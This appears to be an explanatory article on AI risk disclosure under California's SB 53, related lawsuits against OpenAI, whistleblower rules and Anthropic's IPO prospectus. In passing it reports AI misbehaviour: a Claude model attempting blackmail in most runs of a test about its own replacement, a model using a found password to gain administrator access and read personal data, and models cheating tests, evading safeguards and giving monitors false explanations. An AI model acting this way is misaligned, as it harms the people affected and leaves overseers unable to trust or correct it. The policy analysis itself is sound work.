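The first public complaint under SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated high for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that the company didn't appear to have applied them.

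OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

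Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. If a company can interpret an ambiguous promise in its own favour when a model is ready to sell, it has a reason to write vague ones. SB 53 may strengthen that incentive, because a precise promise is now easier to enforce in court.

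The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it means the public can't tell whether officials rejected the complaint, are still considering it or never examined it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Its two claims rest on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines, which may be one reason the state used older laws.

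The unfair competition law carries smaller fines, up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. But it can cover conduct that SB 53 leaves out, including misleading statements about risks that fall short of catastrophe.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI responded to subpoenas (legal demands for information) with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office still doesn't know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

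OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI company had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. When the subpoena arrived, he had said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

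Other lawsuits and federal action could weaken the disclosure laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to replace state AI rules with a national policy. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI argues in a lawsuit that a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry an appeals court ruling could affect disclosure laws across the country.

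### Why employees still matter

Regulators and journalists can ask better questions if someone inside a company tells them what to ask about. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements included a promise never to criticise the company, and that departing employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused. After the report, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

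Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who designs products and notices a danger by chance may not be covered. That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but might have no protection for reporting a danger that doesn't involve a breach of the law.

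Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on whom they tell. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, but doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing Balesni and Korbak, the law's whistleblower section would not clearly have covered their conversations with outside evaluators.

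In the autumn of 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, which DT Next republished, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

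The reporters saw the messages, so their account of the warning doesn't rest only on what anonymous sources remembered. The claim that managers repeatedly ignored such concerns is harder to check because it depends more on what the employees told the reporters. The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and disclosed this in the article.

Pusateri said OpenAI takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security as models become more capable. None of the public documents that SB 53 requires would have included the employees' emails. If the law covered these employees and they had used the anonymous process it requires, the company's directors should have received their warnings within three months, but the public would not have.

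In November, Axios' unnamed sources described similar doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic. They were concerned that training by reward can teach a model to cheat on its tests and bypass safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give false explanations to the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah, some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some wanted training to stop. Others thought the problems could be fixed.

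OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might delay or withhold a model even at a commercial cost. Business Today reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this doesn't make a model safe. Keeping models internal would also reduce public disclosure under SB 53, because a developer that never releases its most dangerous model has to send the state only a confidential summary of the risks.

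## What Anthropic's stock-market prospectus disclosed

Anthropic also had to describe its risks under a much older set of laws when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. An American company that does this must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It made the filing public on 26 October and amended it a week later.

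### Harm to investors

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a prospectus to describe the material factors that make an investment risky. The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, materiality depends on its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

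Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, or leaves out one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, although they can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care.

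*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $50 because of a danger that the prospectus had concealed, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

Section 11 compensates only investors. Someone who bought 100 shares for $8,300 can lose at most $8,300, whether a rival ruins Anthropic or an AI system kills everyone. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would "perform identically". These rules also don't require a company to describe a harm to other people that would never cost its shareholders money.

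Anthropic presented several wider harms as risks to its business. It mentioned the environmental impact of data centres because regulators might respond to public controversy with new charges, and accidents with other companies' models because they could provoke a backlash against the whole industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic also listed the possibility that its models are sentient as a commercial risk.

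Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This legal status doesn't change the test for what the prospectus must disclose. The cover also states that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

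### Why forecasts are risky to publish

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a "safe harbour" for statements about the future. Shareholders generally can't win a private lawsuit over a wrong forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings with it. But the provision, Section 27A of the Securities Act, excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

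If Anthropic had forecast a 2% chance of a serious accident within five years and one happened in the first year, shareholders could argue that the figure was misleading and demand any internal documents in which employees had given higher estimates. If Anthropic had written only that an accident "could" happen, shareholders would have no number to challenge. Courts can still dismiss a lawsuit over an IPO forecast that came with specific warnings, so the exclusion discourages forecasts but doesn't ban them.

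The economic passages show how this can affect what a company quantifies. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic estimated the value of the work done by the world's knowledge workers in 2025 at $40 trillion, and effectively presented that figure as its opportunity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also wrote that AI might bring economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies did, and that its researchers build macroeconomic models to predict AI's effects. The quoted passage includes none of those predictions.

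The prospectus gave investors a $40 trillion estimate of the opportunity but no figure for the disruption. This may be because the $40 trillion is an estimate of the recent past, whereas a figure for lost jobs would be a forecast without the safe harbour's protection. Fear of bad publicity would explain the difference just as well.

### What Anthropic warned about

Most headlines about the filing quoted its phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that Anthropic had disclosed in an earlier draft that its technology "poses" such risks. The wording in the public filing is weaker. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose these risks, particularly if someone misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.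 thezvi objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. With such wording, a company can report concerns without saying whether it shares them.

Anthropic was more direct about the weaknesses of its own tests. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a September draft in which the company said that models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company added in its October filing that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

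The company also disclosed that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that AI systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved. The filing describes the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records of security tests. In one, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic blamed a configuration error by an evaluation partner and said it found no evidence that the models were trying to evade oversight.

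These weaknesses become more serious as Claude does more of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. Anthropic warned investors that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It added that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Yet thezvi reads the same filing as a plan to automate AI research, in which Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

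### What Anthropic has said elsewhere

Anthropic and its staff have been more specific about many of these risks outside the prospectus than in it. The table uses the passages that news outlets quoted from the filing and its September draft.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | People have raised concerns | Dario Amodei: a 10–25% chance. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science: over 10% within a decade |
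| Blackmail by a model | Future models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | Claude Opus 4 attempted it in 84% of runs of one test |
| Undetected misalignment | Measuring alignment may become harder | "Very unlikely" to be both severe and pervasive in the models Anthropic assessed |
| Unemployment | Disruption greater than in the past | Amodei: possibly 10–20% within one to five years |
| Safety spending | "Resource-intensive", with no figure | About 6% of research computing in one week |

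The blackmail figure comes from the system card that Anthropic published in May 2025. The test gave the model compromising information about an engineer who was about to replace it, and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. The 84% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail a real customer, and the cautious wording in the prospectus is defensible. But an investor who read only the prospectus would not know that a Claude model had resorted to blackmail in most runs of a test.

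Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an argument that readers can check. It judges severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. Anthropic grades each line as supporting only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they don't all share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a weakness. The prospectus contains a similar warning about tests, but the quoted passages give no graded conclusion that readers could dispute.

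By November, Anthropic had also warned in the filing that it "may imminently" pass its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The warning gave investors a rough idea of timing but no probability.

### The missing safety budget

In the September draft, Anthropic said that the returns on safety work were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Hindustan Times reported that the company gave no amount for safety spending, and the coverage of the October filing doesn't mention one either. The safe harbour can't explain the missing figure, because past spending isn't a forecast. Anthropic did give a figure for another kind of research, a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects.

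In September Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety during a sample week in July. Investors can't work out a dollar amount from this without knowing how much of Anthropic's computing goes to research. According to Mint, the company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Assuming the sample week was typical, safety computing cost about $108 million over the six months if a fifth of that spending was for research, and about $432 million if four-fifths was.

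Neither sum includes salaries, which could be the larger expense for work that needs many researchers and few chips. The 6% depends on whether Anthropic counts dual-purpose work, such as training on human feedback, as safety. It also covers a single week, which could be unusual. The figure is still more informative than the word "resource-intensive", and publishing it every quarter would show whether safety work was growing as fast as the rest of Anthropic's research.

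### Counting pages

Many reports compared the length of Anthropic's list of risks with that of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June 2026.

| Document | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

Anthropic added about 13 pages on risks between its September draft and its October filing, but their share of the document fell because the rest grew faster. Page totals also depend on what is counted. For the October filing, Fortune reported about 94 pages on risks out of roughly 300, while Mint called it a 400-page prospectus. The September draft is probably the better comparison with SpaceX's filing, since its 261 pages cover only the main body.

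By any of these counts, Anthropic wrote far more about risk than SpaceX did, but its pages cover much more than dangerous AI, including chip supplies from Taiwan, reliance on a few large customers, a dispute with the Pentagon and the company's unusual share structure. Counting only the pages on catastrophic harm would measure candour about AI more fairly, although repetition could inflate that count too. Readers also can't tell from the totals whose models are more dangerous. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they list.

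### Candour or self-protection

A few weeks before the filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had risked unusually little by talking about extinction, which had helped distinguish it from its rivals. Anthropic's officers and directors would sign a registration statement, however, and the website argued that legal liability would force the company to write down what it really believed.

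Some of the warnings fit this view because they are poor advertising, such as the gaps in monitoring and Anthropic's admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. But Anthropic had already published much of the rest. In July it disclosed the first break-ins by its models, and its August risk report discussed models that recognise when they are being tested.

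SpaceX was subject to the same law and wrote less than half as much, so the law alone doesn't explain the length of Anthropic's list. Anthropic may have faced more legal risk for omitting dangers it had already warned about. If Amodei had told the public that AI might destroy humanity and the prospectus had omitted the subject, shareholders could have quoted him in court. A developer that has said nothing about a risk has less to explain, so the same liability could discourage other developers from looking for dangers.

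Self-protection better explains how Anthropic worded the warnings. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described its release decisions as judgement calls and said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. After an accident, Anthropic could tell shareholders that it had warned them. The phrase "could adversely affect our business" can describe both a risk with a 50% chance and one with a 0.1% chance, so a reader of all 93 pages may still not know which risks to worry about. Item 105 is meant to limit this problem. It calls for a concise discussion and requires a summary of no more than two pages when the list of risks is longer than 15 pages.

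A long list of risks doesn't fully protect a company, because courts have held that a warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as hypothetical. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to describe the four break-ins as well as the risk of more. Anthropic's potential liability seems to have given it more reason to disclose risks and past incidents than to disclose probabilities.

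*Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing". Those critics would expect the warnings in the prospectus to attract buyers by making the technology sound powerful. thezvi instead thinks the company played down the danger to resemble a normal business. The warnings didn't deter buyers, and the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Buyers may have heard the warnings before, or may have cared only about risks they would survive.

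The SEC's letters to Anthropic could show how much of the text the company volunteered. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that, during the confidential review, SEC staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing of 2 November contained new text on AI safety. The addition might reflect such a request, a recent event or Anthropic's own choice. The SEC usually releases its letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which in this case means about mid-December 2026.
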